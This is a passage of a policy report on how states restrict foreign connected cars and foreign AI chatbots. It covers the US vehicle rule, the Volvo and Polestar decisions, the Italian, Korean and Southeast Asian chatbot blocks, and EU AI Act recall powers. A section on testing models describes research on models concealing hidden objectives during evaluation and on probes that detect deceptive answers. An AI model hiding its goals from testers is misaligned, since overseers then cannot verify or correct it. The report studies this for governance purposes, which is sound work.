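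In March 2024 the bureau was considering a rule covering six systems: operating systems, telematics (the unit that reports the car's data and receives commands), driver assistance, automated driving, satellite and cellular links, and battery management. In most of the 57 comments, respondents asked for a narrower rule. The bureau agreed that covering all six would be too broad, and concluded that telematics was one of the main routes by which a hostile state could reach a car's data and controls.

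As a result, American carmakers may still fit Chinese cameras, radar and lidar. Leaving these sensors out of the rule makes sense against spying, because a camera can only send its pictures out through the car's radio link, and the rule restricts who may supply that link. The rule protects less well against sabotage. A sensor could cause a crash without using the radio link, by feeding the car a false picture at a chosen moment, and the rule also leaves out firmware, which would contain the code for such an attack. There is no public sign that anyone has tried this, and it would take an attacker far more work than sending a command over the mobile network.

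Another exclusion covers software components that existed before 17 March 2026, as long as no company with a forbidden link maintains or changes them afterwards. This spares carmakers from rewriting years of old code. It also bars the developer who knows the code best from repairing it, so a carmaker has to find someone else to fix a flaw or leave it in place.

### What compliance costs

The known costs fall on particular companies, and AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026), a Reuters report, describes several. General Motors has told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027, and will move production of its Buick Envision from China to Kansas in 2028. Pirelli, the Italian tyre maker, warned that the rule could ban one of its products because it has a large Chinese shareholder. The Italian government then limited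 how many board members that shareholder could appoint, and Pirelli said it would make the product in the United States.

Pirelli's case shows that the rule extends into another country's company law, which a test of the tyre could not have done. The Italian curbs reduced the shareholder's influence, which the rule is meant to address.

The Rhodium Group expects the hardware ban to be more cumbersome than the software ban and to take longer. In 2024 the suppliers' association MEMA asked whether the restrictions would apply to "a single line of code" from a global team. Tariffs make it hard to tell how much of any cost comes from the rule. The 52.5 percent tariff on Ford's Chinese-built Lincoln, for instance, would be reason enough to move the factory.

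### Why Volvo and not Polestar?

Comparing Volvo Cars and Polestar is the closest thing to an experiment on how the rule works. China's Geely holds a majority of both, so each needed a specific authorisation to keep selling cars after model year 2026. Volvo got one in May 2026, but Polestar did not.

| | Volvo Cars | Polestar |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable car | EX90, built in South Carolina | Polestar 3, built on the same line with the same software and much of the same hardware |
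| What the company offered | Talks on its governance, technology and data security. Any commitments are secret | Several rounds of answers, and talks on where it stores data, who can see it, audits, reporting and independent security assessments |
| Decision | Authorised in May 2026 | Refused in June 2026 |
| Reasons given in public | None | None |
| Position since | Continues to import and sell, but must still meet the rule's specifications across its American range | Sells its existing stock and services its cars, but may not sell cars from model year 2027 onwards |

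Volvo Cars (2026) announced its authorisation in a statement that also listed an investment of more than $1.3 billion in South Carolina, over 2,000 jobs there, and 281 dealers employing about 11,500 people. Bloomberg's *Volvo Car Avoids US Ban on Connected Vehicles Tied to China* (2026) called the outcome an agreement with the Trump administration.

Polestar says it expected the same result as Volvo. Carscoops' *Polestar Tells Dealers It Still Doesn't Know Why It Was Banned* (2026) describes a letter to dealers, seen by The Wall Street Journal, from Peter Wexler, Polestar's head of product in the United States. According to Polestar, Commerce officials said last year that they were preparing to approve its application. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler reportedly told Polestar's managers that if Volvo won approval, Polestar could reasonably expect it too. Wexler wrote that treating the two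 companies differently was "contrary to law".

The EX90 and the Polestar 3 share a platform, so a purely technical explanation for treating them differently is unlikely. If the software in an EX90 is acceptable under certain conditions, the same software in a Polestar 3 ought to be acceptable under the same conditions. But an authorisation also covers the company, which sends software updates after the sale, and the two companies differ. *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban* reports that Polestar has struggled to make a profit and has repeatedly needed money from Geely and its chairman, Li Shufu. Officials judging how much influence China could exert might reasonably count that dependence against Polestar.

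Volvo's larger role in the US economy is another possible explanation. Its factory and dealers employ thousands of Americans, while the Polestar 3 is the only Polestar made in the country. The rule's list of risks does not include jobs, but the list is open-ended. Volvo devoted more of its statement to jobs than to data security, which suggests that the company thought jobs mattered.

A dealer suing for compensation blames Polestar itself, according to Carscoops' *$25M Dealer Lawsuit Says Polestar Rigged Its Own US Ban* (2026). The claim deserves caution because the dealer has a financial interest in it, and it is hard to reconcile with the letter's account of a year spent answering questions. Still, Polestar had little to lose. The United States accounted for 6 percent of its sales in the first quarter and Europe for 78 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts estimated that about $250 million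 in 2027 revenue was at risk, or 5 percent of group sales, according to TTNews' *Chinese tech rule blocks future Polestar U.S. models*.

Polestar also gave up its best chance of learning the reasons when it said on 25 June that it would not appeal, since an appeal would have required the department to explain the refusal in writing. In August it was still asking the department for an explanation. The 45 days have passed, but the rule lets a refused company ask for reconsideration at any time if it has new facts. The latest public statement is Polestar's half-year report, filed on 3 September, which confirmed the refusal. DIGITIMES's *BIS blocks Polestar authorization, forcing new vehicles out of US market* (2026) describes a major restructuring of Polestar's American business.

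Some secrecy is justified, because an application contains details of a company's security that would help an attacker. The department could protect those details and still publish the kind of conditions it accepted from Volvo, such as local data storage or American control of updates. Unless it does, the next Chinese-owned applicant cannot know what to offer, and outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was based on security or politics.

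### The Lincoln Nautilus

The rule is hard to interpret even for an American company such as Ford. American engineers write the Lincoln Nautilus's software, but workers in China install it. In June Ford said the installation in China meant it needed government approval, and it applied for an authorisation to import the 2027 model from January.

By August, talks with the Commerce Department had shown that the Nautilus needs no authorisation, according to Carscoops' *Ford Will Stop Importing Lincoln's Best-Seller From China* (2026), which cites Reuters. Ford announced at the same time that it would stop importing the model and build more Lincolns in the United States from 2030. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said the connected-vehicle rule partly influenced the decision. The 2030 date coincides with the start of the hardware ban. It also falls after President Trump's term, so Ford could still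 change its mind.

The department's reading fits the purpose of the rule, because a worker who loads finished software into a car on an assembly line has little say over what the software does. Somebody at the factory could still alter the software, but Ford can reduce that risk by checking the code when the cars arrive.

### The Connected Vehicle Security Act

Some members of Congress want to replace the bureau's discretion with a statute. Senators Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, are the main sponsors of the Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026. It would restrict vehicles from what American law calls "foreign entities of concern" and set an ownership threshold of 15 percent.

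A fixed percentage is easier to apply than the rule's open-ended test of control, because companies can count shares and officials don't have to judge what a "dominant minority" is. But a 15 percent threshold catches some shareholders who control nothing. BAIC, a Chinese state-owned carmaker, and Li Shufu of Geely each hold a little under 10 percent of Mercedes-Benz. Together they exceed the threshold, so the treatment of Mercedes would depend on whether the law combines their stakes. A threshold alone would also miss an investor with 10 percent and a special share, whom the present rule can cover. Volvo is far above the threshold, and its future would depend on whether the final text allows authorisations.

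The Senate commerce committee approved the bill on 22 July, unanimously according to *Sen. Bernie Moreno's Bill to Crack Down on Chinese Vehicles* (Curtis, 2026), but senators disagreed about its scope. *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that the bill would need substantial revision before it could become law.

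Moreno presented the bill to the committee as protection against a "massive national security threat", according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026). The sponsors also state a commercial aim. The full title of a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), includes the words "Strengthen American Auto Industry". Both aims can be sincere, and both appeal to voters in Ohio and Michigan, where many people build cars.

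In the consultation on the Commerce rule, manufacturers and suppliers mostly asked for fewer restrictions on parts and more time. But carmakers want more restrictions on rival cars. In December 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most of the large carmakers selling in the United States, urged Washington to keep Chinese state-backed carmakers from opening American factories. A company that buys Chinese parts and competes with Chinese cars would do best under a rule that admits the parts and excludes the cars. The present rule does roughly this with cameras and lidar, though the bureau also has a security reason for the distinction.

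The bill's sponsors seem to want a statute partly because a president can bargain away a regulation. Roll Call's *Vote on Chinese car imports bill sought as Xi meets with Trump* (2026) reports that two senators pressed for a floor vote on 24 September, while Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. Members of both chambers announced on 3 December that they had agreed on a bill. It is not yet law, but Moreno expects a vote in the week of 7 December, according to Claims Journal's *Bill to Ban Chinese Cars Headed for Vote Next Week, Moreno Says* (2026).

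### Keeping cars away from bases

Other governments worried about Chinese cars have mostly restricted where the cars may go. Israel's army barred them from bases and in late 2025 began to take back several hundred that it had issued to officers. In February 2026 Poland's army barred Chinese-made cars from its protected sites and forbade staff to connect work phones to the cars. The cars could still enter clinics, libraries and other places on military land that are open to the public. In Britain individual sites have set their own limits. The i Paper reported in 2025 that staff at RAF Wyton, a military intelligence base, had to park cars with Chinese components at least two miles away. China has also restricted where Teslas may go.

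These exclusions impose almost no burden and apply mainly where a recording would do the most harm. Private buyers keep their choice of car, and a guard at a gate can enforce the rule by looking at the car's badge. The guard cannot tell from the badge, however, whether a European car contains a Chinese modem. RAF Wyton's reported limit on components covers such cars in principle, but no guard could check for compliance.

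Cars also gather useful information away from military bases. The location history of an officer's car shows where the officer lives and when the unit works late. Israel's recall addresses that problem, unlike a parking ban. Neither measure helps against the danger that Ruter investigated, a command that stops many vehicles at once, because those vehicles would be on public roads. For a country with few Chinese cars, site exclusions are probably enough for now, but they become less useful as the number of cars grows.

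### High-risk suppliers in the European Union

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader power in its revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The EU could identify countries that pose a serious cybersecurity concern, list high-risk suppliers from them, and restrict those suppliers' components in 18 critical sectors. Mobile phone operators would have to remove the listed suppliers' key components within three years of the list's publication. The other sectors the Commission named include connected and automated vehicles.

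For most sectors, the Commission would require a risk assessment and a study of the economic effects before any restriction. The Commission or at least three member states can request the risk assessment. The US rule instead bans a whole class of transactions and then considers exceptions one company at a time. The European process is slower and gives Chinese suppliers years to become harder to replace, but it should also produce a published reason for each restriction.

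The proposal is also more cautious because European carmakers are more exposed to China. Volvo and Polestar are Swedish but Chinese-owned, Mercedes has Chinese shareholders, and Volkswagen and BMW depend on sales in China. A ban like the American one would affect several of the EU's own carmakers before most Chinese ones.

### Remote access as a safety requirement

China regards remote access to cars as a safety measure. A mandatory national standard of 2026 requires makers to remotely monitor and manage cars with assisted driving. The requirement is meant to address failures like the one in March 2025, when three students died after a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on a Chinese motorway. Seconds earlier, its driver-assistance system had warned of an obstacle and the driver had taken over. With remote access, a maker can find a pattern of late warnings across its fleet, restrict drivers who keep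 ignoring the road, and switch off a function until a repair is ready.

The American rule was written to stop cars from sending data to China or receiving commands from there. A Chinese carmaker must build in both capabilities to follow the standard at home, so complying in China requires equipment that the United States treats as a danger.

The United States and China each accept remote management of cars by companies they can compel, but distrust it when the other government can compel the company. The American rule forbids companies under Chinese or Russian control to supply the remote link. It does not restrict remote links in general, and American makers monitor and update their cars all the time. China lets Tesla update its cars there but requires the company to keep the cars' data in the country.

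A country that imports cars from both could treat a Chinese maker's link to its cars like the link to a driverless taxi, and require a local company to run it. That company would hold the data and approve each command, and could refuse an order to stop the fleet. But it would still depend on the maker to write the updates and explain the faults, and it could miss a harmful change hidden in an ordinary update.

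Chinese makers should find this arrangement easier to offer than most other makers would, because the standard already requires them to build the monitoring system. They would only have to move its controls to the host country and train an operator there. A small market may not justify even that expense, but a small country could ask for the same arrangement as its neighbours and share the operator with them.

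## Blocking and conditioning foreign AI models

A host country can hold a foreign car at the port until the maker accepts its conditions, but a chatbot runs on its maker's servers and reaches users through a browser, an app or another company's product. The host can act only through what it controls, such as internet providers, app stores and any office the maker has in the country. In practice, it puts pressure on the company. This works if the company wants to stay in the market, but much less well if it doesn't or if people have already copied the model.

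### Five blocks compared

| Block | Hazard named | Legal power | Length | What the maker changed, and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | Unlawful use of personal data, no age check | Urgent limit on data processing under EU privacy law | About four weeks, to 28 April 2023 | Objection forms (Europe or wider), age question (Italy) |
| Italy, DeepSeek | Unlawful use of personal data, storage in China | The same | From 30 January 2025, still in force in March 2026 | Withdrew its app from Italian stores |
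| South Korea, DeepSeek | Undisclosed transfers of personal data abroad | Regulator's recommendation, which the company accepted | New downloads only, 15 February to 28 April 2025 | Korean privacy terms, a way to refuse transfers |
| Indonesia, Grok | Sexual images of real people without consent | Ministry's power over online services | 10 January to 1 February 2026 | Limits on editing photos (worldwide) and on generating images (where illegal) |
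| Malaysia, Grok | The same | Communications regulator's order | 11 to 23 January 2026 | The same |

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets a national authority limit or ban such processing. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types, so OpenAI closed the service to Italian users itself, and the Garante did not need to have internet providers block the site.

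The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that OpenAI wrote to the regulator on 6 and 7 April, offering to cooperate and asking it to revoke the order. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the conditions the regulator then set. OpenAI had to explain its use of data before people signed up, and to stop claiming that its contract with users justified training on their data. It had to let people correct or erase false statements about themselves. It also had to start asking users their ages immediately and introduce a proper age check by the end of September. The service returned on 28 April, ahead of the 30 April deadline, according to Fortune (2023).

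Some of the changes spread beyond Italy. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI gave all European users a form to keep their chats out of training. But Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) describes the age question, which relied on users' honesty, as a measure for Italian users. OpenAI probably extended the form because the same privacy law applies across the EU and other authorities could have demanded it too.

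In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered a six-month public information campaign, but the Court of Rome (2026) annulled the decision in March. The court held that only Ireland's authority could lead the case after February 2024, when OpenAI's Irish office was recognised as its EU base. *Establish, Then Escape* (2026) objects that the launch-period breaches came before the Irish office existed, so Ireland may have no power over them either. If that is right, a company can escape penalties for breaches at launch by opening an EU office before it is fined.

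The block achieved more than the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the block with changes to a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and notes that no other European authority has issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. A host that can cut off access while it investigates has more leverage than one that can only impose a fine years later.

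### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its chatbot app worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked it how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores and that EU privacy law did not apply to it. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) then limited the company's processing of Italian users' data, with no end date. The reasons included a privacy policy available only in English, storage of data in China and the lack of a legal representative in the EU.

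The order was also hard to enforce because DeepSeek had no representative in the EU whom the Garante could hold responsible. When the Garante checked, the app was gone but the website still worked for registered users.

Another Italian authority later treated DeepSeek as a company doing business in Italy. In April 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed an investigation into chatbots' false answers after DeepSeek promised to put permanent warnings in Italian below its chat window and to invest in reducing such errors. The Cross-Border Data Forum article therefore seems to go too far in describing DeepSeek as effectively excluded from Italy, even though one authority forbids it to handle Italians' data.

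South Korea's privacy regulator recommended, but did not order, that DeepSeek pause its app. Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reports that DeepSeek agreed and stopped new downloads on 15 February 2025. The regulator found that, without users' consent, the app had sent the text they typed to Volcano, a Chinese cloud service owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance.

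Downloads resumed on 28 April. DeepSeek had published a Korean privacy policy, named the four foreign companies that receive data, and let users refuse the transfers, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The regulator could not yet confirm that DeepSeek had deleted the text already sent to Volcano.

Korea got more concessions from DeepSeek than the Garante did, perhaps because it demanded less. Korean users kept the service throughout, and DeepSeek could return to the app stores by changing its terms and settings, without changing its chatbot's answers.

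### Grok in Southeast Asia

Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photos of women and children into sexual images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia a day later. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) describes them as the first countries to do so. The Philippines followed. Malaysia had already warned X, whose safeguards depended largely on users reporting images after the fact, according to an RSIS commentary (2026).

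On 14 January X announced two limits, quoted by the German broadcaster DW. It would stop Grok everywhere from editing photos to put real people in revealing clothing, but would block the generation of new images of that kind only where they are illegal. A maker can therefore apply one rule worldwide and leave another feature on wherever the law permits it.

The day after the announcement, reporters at The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit images, although X had said it would restrict that to paying subscribers. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January after X confirmed that the required safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Indonesia restored access on 1 February. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* reports that the ministry had received written commitments from X, promised to test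 them continuously and could block Grok again. Indonesia's arrangement is better, since X's first announcement had proved unreliable.

It is hard to say how much of the change the blocks caused. Several other governments had also demanded information or threatened to suspend X, and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes the worldwide limit as a response to pressure from many countries.

### Registration before launch in China

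Italy, South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia acted after people had started using a service, whereas China requires approval before launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials apply this requirement to practically every public chatbot. Models that a company uses only internally are exempt.

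The company tests the model itself and submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which runs its own checks before the national office decides. A 2024 technical standard required the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them political. At least 90 percent of a sample of answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

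None of these steps names foreign companies, yet they keep most foreign models out. A foreign company would have to train its model to follow Chinese censorship, and foreign investors face limits on owning internet services. Under the 2024 standard, developers who build on another company's model were also supposed to use one that the regulator had already accepted. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, overwhelmingly Chinese. It can also get foreign services blocked if they break the rules, and China's national filtering system already blocks many foreign services. Apple turned to a local partner, as Tesla had for mapping, and in February 2025 Alibaba confirmed that its AI would run on iPhones sold in China. Some American developers do not offer their models in China anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of their absence is due to China's rules.

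China shows that a state can keep most of its public away from foreign chatbots if it controls the network and checks services before launch. Few democracies would want to filter the internet this way, but they could still require checks before launch, at least for companies that need business customers in the country.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The EU now has a power that it could use against a dangerous model itself. The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a class the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The code of practice for these makers lists four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The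 European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can proceed as follows:

1. Demand documents and internal test results from the maker (Article 91).
2. Test the model itself or appoint independent experts, if the documents are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk. A panel of scientists can trigger this with a formal alert. The Commission can ask for access through the maker's programming interface or for the source code (Article 92).
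3. Hold a "structured dialogue" with the maker. If the maker offers commitments that reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.
4. Request that the maker comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
5. Fine a maker that ignores the request up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Article 101).

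The dialogue is optional. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", but the Act does not repeat that condition for a recall. A maker would surely argue in court that a recall, as the harsher measure, cannot need less evidence, so the Commission would be wise to evaluate first in every case.

The Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026. Makers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the underlying duties. No restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 is publicly known. The power is based on conduct and applies equally to French and American models. It also covers the whole EU market, which should make an order harder for a maker to ignore than one from a single member state.

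### Privacy, content and security

The Italian and Korean cases concerned privacy, and the Grok blocks concerned content. When the concern is security, governments have mostly restricted what their own staff can use. Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, and several other governments took similar steps. American products have since faced similar restrictions in Europe. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) reports that on 26 October 2026 Sweden stopped government employees from using the browser versions of both products because of concerns about data processing. Swedish citizens can still use them at home.

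No national block known so far has been based on concerns about loss of control, or about help with weapons or other catastrophic misuse. The nearest case was a decision by the supplier's government, in which host countries had no part. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report that someone had bypassed their safeguards, and Anthropic shut off access. Masnick (2026), a critic of the decision, notes that Anthropic had presented this class of model as unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

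Host countries have probably acted on privacy and content because they already had the laws and could easily get the evidence. Anyone can read a privacy policy or see a fake nude picture. Gathering evidence that a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires specialists and secure facilities, and publishing that evidence might spread the danger. A government that waited for visible harm, as Indonesia and Malaysia did, would act too late to prevent a catastrophe.

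### Private networks, resale and copies

The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky found that after Italy's 2023 order, the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for evading blocks rose. Indonesia and Malaysia had internet providers stop looking up Grok's addresses, but users could get around this by changing a setting or using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* quotes a post from Grok's X account describing the Malaysian block as "pretty lightweight".

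Such blocks still reduce use, because hospitals, banks and public offices will rarely evade an order and a service that is harder to reach loses casual users. That was probably enough against Grok, since fewer people making fake nude pictures means fewer victims. A block would do little to stop a determined criminal, and one skilled criminal may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Other companies can also resell a blocked model. NOVA AI, one of the firms in the Italian competition case, offers several makers' chatbots through a single app. A host that blocks a chatbot must find out which such services carry the same model. Microsoft had added DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud service the day before the Garante acted. This was better for privacy, since users' data went to Microsoft and not to China, but any flaw in the model's behaviour would have remained.

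Open-weight models are the hardest to control. DeepSeek published R1's weights ten days before the Italian order, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. The maker cannot recall copies from other people's computers, and those people can remove the model's safeguards. It is unclear how the recall power in Article 93 applies to models, because the AI Act defines recall only for finished AI systems. The Commission could ask a maker to stop distributing the files and keep future versions closed, and could press the websites that host the files to remove them. It would have to act before release to prevent any copying.

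### What a host can learn from a model's outputs

Without the maker's help, an official can test a closed model only by sending it questions and reading the answers. This is enough to check some of the conditions in the cases above. An Indonesian official can ask Grok for a forbidden picture and see whether it refuses. A Korean official can check that the button for refusing data transfers exists, but cannot check that a server in China has deleted the old messages.

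Dangerous abilities and intentions are much harder to check. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that behavioural tests can measure bias and show that a model has a particular ability. But these tests cannot show that a model lacks a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing gives the same answers as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu compared the evidence that laws in several regions accept with the access that independent testers can get. In all seven of their main cases, testers could not check at least one claim the law relied on.

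This limit matters more for admitting a model than for refusing one. A host that gets a model to give working instructions for a nerve agent has enough evidence to refuse it or require fixes. If the model declines a thousand times, the host has learned only that its testers failed, and a more skilled person might succeed.

Access to a model's internals would help a host look for hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. The experiments used prepared scenarios, and the researchers knew which answers were deceptive. A hidden objective that nobody has thought of would be harder to detect, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that the methods are not yet mature. Developers have full access to their models and still cannot rule out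 such objectives, so a host that demanded proof of their absence would have to refuse every advanced model, including its own.

A host also needs to know that the model it tested is the one its citizens use. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) statistically compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models with answers from the original files. Eleven gave measurably different answers, perhaps because the companies had compressed the models to save money. The test needed only about ten answers per question.

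A host country cannot get the original files of a closed model, but it can store the model's answers on the day of approval and compare them with later ones. From this comparison, the host can tell that something has changed, but not what changed or whether the change is dangerous. It could therefore require notice of each new version, much as the Dutch vehicle authority approved one numbered version of Tesla's software. The host should test through ordinary user accounts, because a maker could treat an account it knows is official differently.

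Any host country with enough computing power can run an open-weight model in its own laboratory, examine the model's internal signals and be certain which version it has tested. It can warn hospitals and companies about what it finds, but it cannot make everyone delete the files.

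## Estimating whether a refusal will change the maker's conduct

Refusing a foreign system reduces danger elsewhere only if the maker changes the product in response. An official can estimate beforehand, at least roughly, whether the maker will do so.

### The maker's arithmetic

A maker that leaves a market loses the profit it earned there. A maker that complies keeps the profit but has to pay for the change, and it may lose money in other countries whose governments notice the concession and demand the same. It therefore complies if

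*profit from the host market > cost of complying + losses from the precedent*

The maker must then decide where to apply the change. It does so worldwide if

*cost of running two versions > profit the change would lose in other markets*

In this invented example, a developer has sales of $40 billion a year and a profit margin of 30 percent. The host country accounts for 1 percent of sales, or $400 million, which yields $120 million a year in profit. If the host sets a condition that costs $50 million a year, the developer accepts and still makes $70 million there. If the condition costs $1 billion a year, the developer leaves. Nine such hosts acting together would put $1.08 billion in annual profit at stake, just enough to make the $1 billion condition worth accepting.

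The nine hosts gain from acting together only if one piece of work, such as a safer way of training the developer's models, satisfies them all. They would not gain if each demanded its own data centre, because each host would then add to the developer's costs as well as its profits.

A developer may reject a condition that is cheap on its own because accepting it could set a precedent. Suppose other countries copy the $50 million condition, and each copy costs the developer another $50 million. With one copy, the total is $100 million, still less than the $120 million at stake. With two, it is $150 million, and the developer does better to refuse, provided its refusal discourages other countries from copying the condition.

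Real figures are harder to find. Google Korea's reported revenue for 2024 was less than a tenth of the lowest outside estimate of what Google earned in the country. An average margin can also mislead. A developer has already paid to train its model, so leaving one country saves only the cost of serving users there, and the profit it gives up may be well above 30 percent of sales. But a developer short of computing power can sell the freed capacity elsewhere, so a small host's market may be worth almost nothing to it. Leicht warns in *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how countries without leading developers should buy AI, that exporters may redirect scarce capacity to uses they consider more important.

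The number of hosts needed also depends on how far ahead the developer looks. If the $1 billion were a one-off expense and the developer looked three years ahead, three hosts would be enough instead of nine. The developer knows the cost of complying better than anyone and has a reason to exaggerate it. An official can get around this by asking for something the developer already does for another government, which should cost little to extend.

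### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide although the law binds them only in Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and set out five conditions for it, which fit the arithmetic closely:

- Market size. The company must have too much to lose by leaving.
- Regulatory capacity. Officials must be able to detect breaches and punish them. A company that expects no enforcement can ignore the rule and keep the profit.
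- Strict standards. A product that meets the strictest rule usually satisfies looser ones too, so only a strict rule can become the common version.
- Inelastic targets. The rule must apply to something that cannot move away. A company can relocate its headquarters, but not its Italian users.
- Non-divisibility. The company must find it too expensive or difficult to make a separate version for the regulated market.

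Bradford also distinguishes companies that adopt a rule worldwide from governments that copy it into their own law. Makers fear setting a precedent that other governments will copy. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that opposes the EU's rules for large platforms, complains that copycat laws elsewhere could multiply the damage to American firms. A host that hopes other governments will follow its example therefore gives the maker a stronger reason to resist the first demand.

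AI developers often fail the last condition, because software is easy to divide by country. Suppose the imaginary developer can run a filter in one country for $5 million a year, while applying it everywhere would lose $100 million in profit from annoyed customers. The developer will apply the filter only in that country. But if complying there required training a second model for $2 billion, and selling the safer model elsewhere would lose only $300 million, the developer would be better off selling the safer model to everyone.

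Hosts that want to change a product worldwide should therefore try to influence how the maker trains it, although training is the hardest thing to check from outside. A requirement to test before release is easier to verify, but the maker can get around it by launching the untested model at home and elsewhere on the original date, then releasing it in the strict host country some months later.

### What the host gives up

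In the same example, suppose users in the host country pay $400 million a year for a service worth $1 billion to them. If they have no substitute, a refusal costs them $600 million a year, five times what the developer loses. If a rival service would give them a net benefit of $500 million a year, the loss falls to $100 million. A maker is more likely to believe a threat of refusal when its customers can go elsewhere.

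The model that replaces a refused one may be less safe. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Kimi K3 was less capable than the best closed models. It completed a simulated intrusion in one of ten attempts, while they succeeded in six or seven with their safeguards switched off. Even so, if a host refuses a closed model over a flaw in its safeguards, more people there could end up using a model with hardly any safeguards.

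Leicht thinks that in a country without the best AI, companies would compete against better-equipped rivals, officials would face a flood of AI-written filings, and security services would defend against attackers with stronger tools. This is plausible if the refusal lasts years and covers every leading model, but it is a much weaker objection to refusing one model while others remain on sale. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, so losing a frontier model is mainly a future danger. With physical goods, the harm is a higher price, as Movia expected with European buses.

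### Retaliation

The supplier country can add to these costs. Suppose the host exports $5 billion of goods a year to the supplier country, which imposes a 10 percent tariff on them. If trade stayed the same, the tariff would come to $500 million a year, more than four times the developer's profit in the host. Exporters would not bear all of it, but they might still persuade their government that the condition was not worth keeping.

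The United States has made such threats repeatedly since 2025. That February, a White House memorandum empowered the trade representative to reopen investigations into the digital services taxes of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration warns France and other nations about tax on Big Tech*. That summer, President Trump warned "all Countries with Digital Taxes, Legislation, Rules, or Regulations" of extra tariffs. Daily Torch (2026), an advocacy site that supports this policy, reports that the administration also opened a Section 301 case over Brazil's digital policies in July 2025 and warned South Korea in December that it could be next. Trump did impose a tariff on Brazil in summer 2025, partly over Brazilian orders to American social media companies, although his main complaint was the prosecution of former president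 Jair Bolsonaro.

In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European services and named companies including SAP and the AI developer Mistral (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). The threat also covered other countries that follow an EU-style strategy (Bloomberg, *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy*, 2025). By April 2026 the office had further Section 301 actions in draft (Hubacker, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*, 2026).

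The harshest threat came in June 2026, when Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning new digital taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. PBS found it unclear how he would carry out the threat. In July he announced an investigation of the EU over fines on American technology companies that he considered unfair, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). ITIF's *Trump Administration Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) welcomed the plan.

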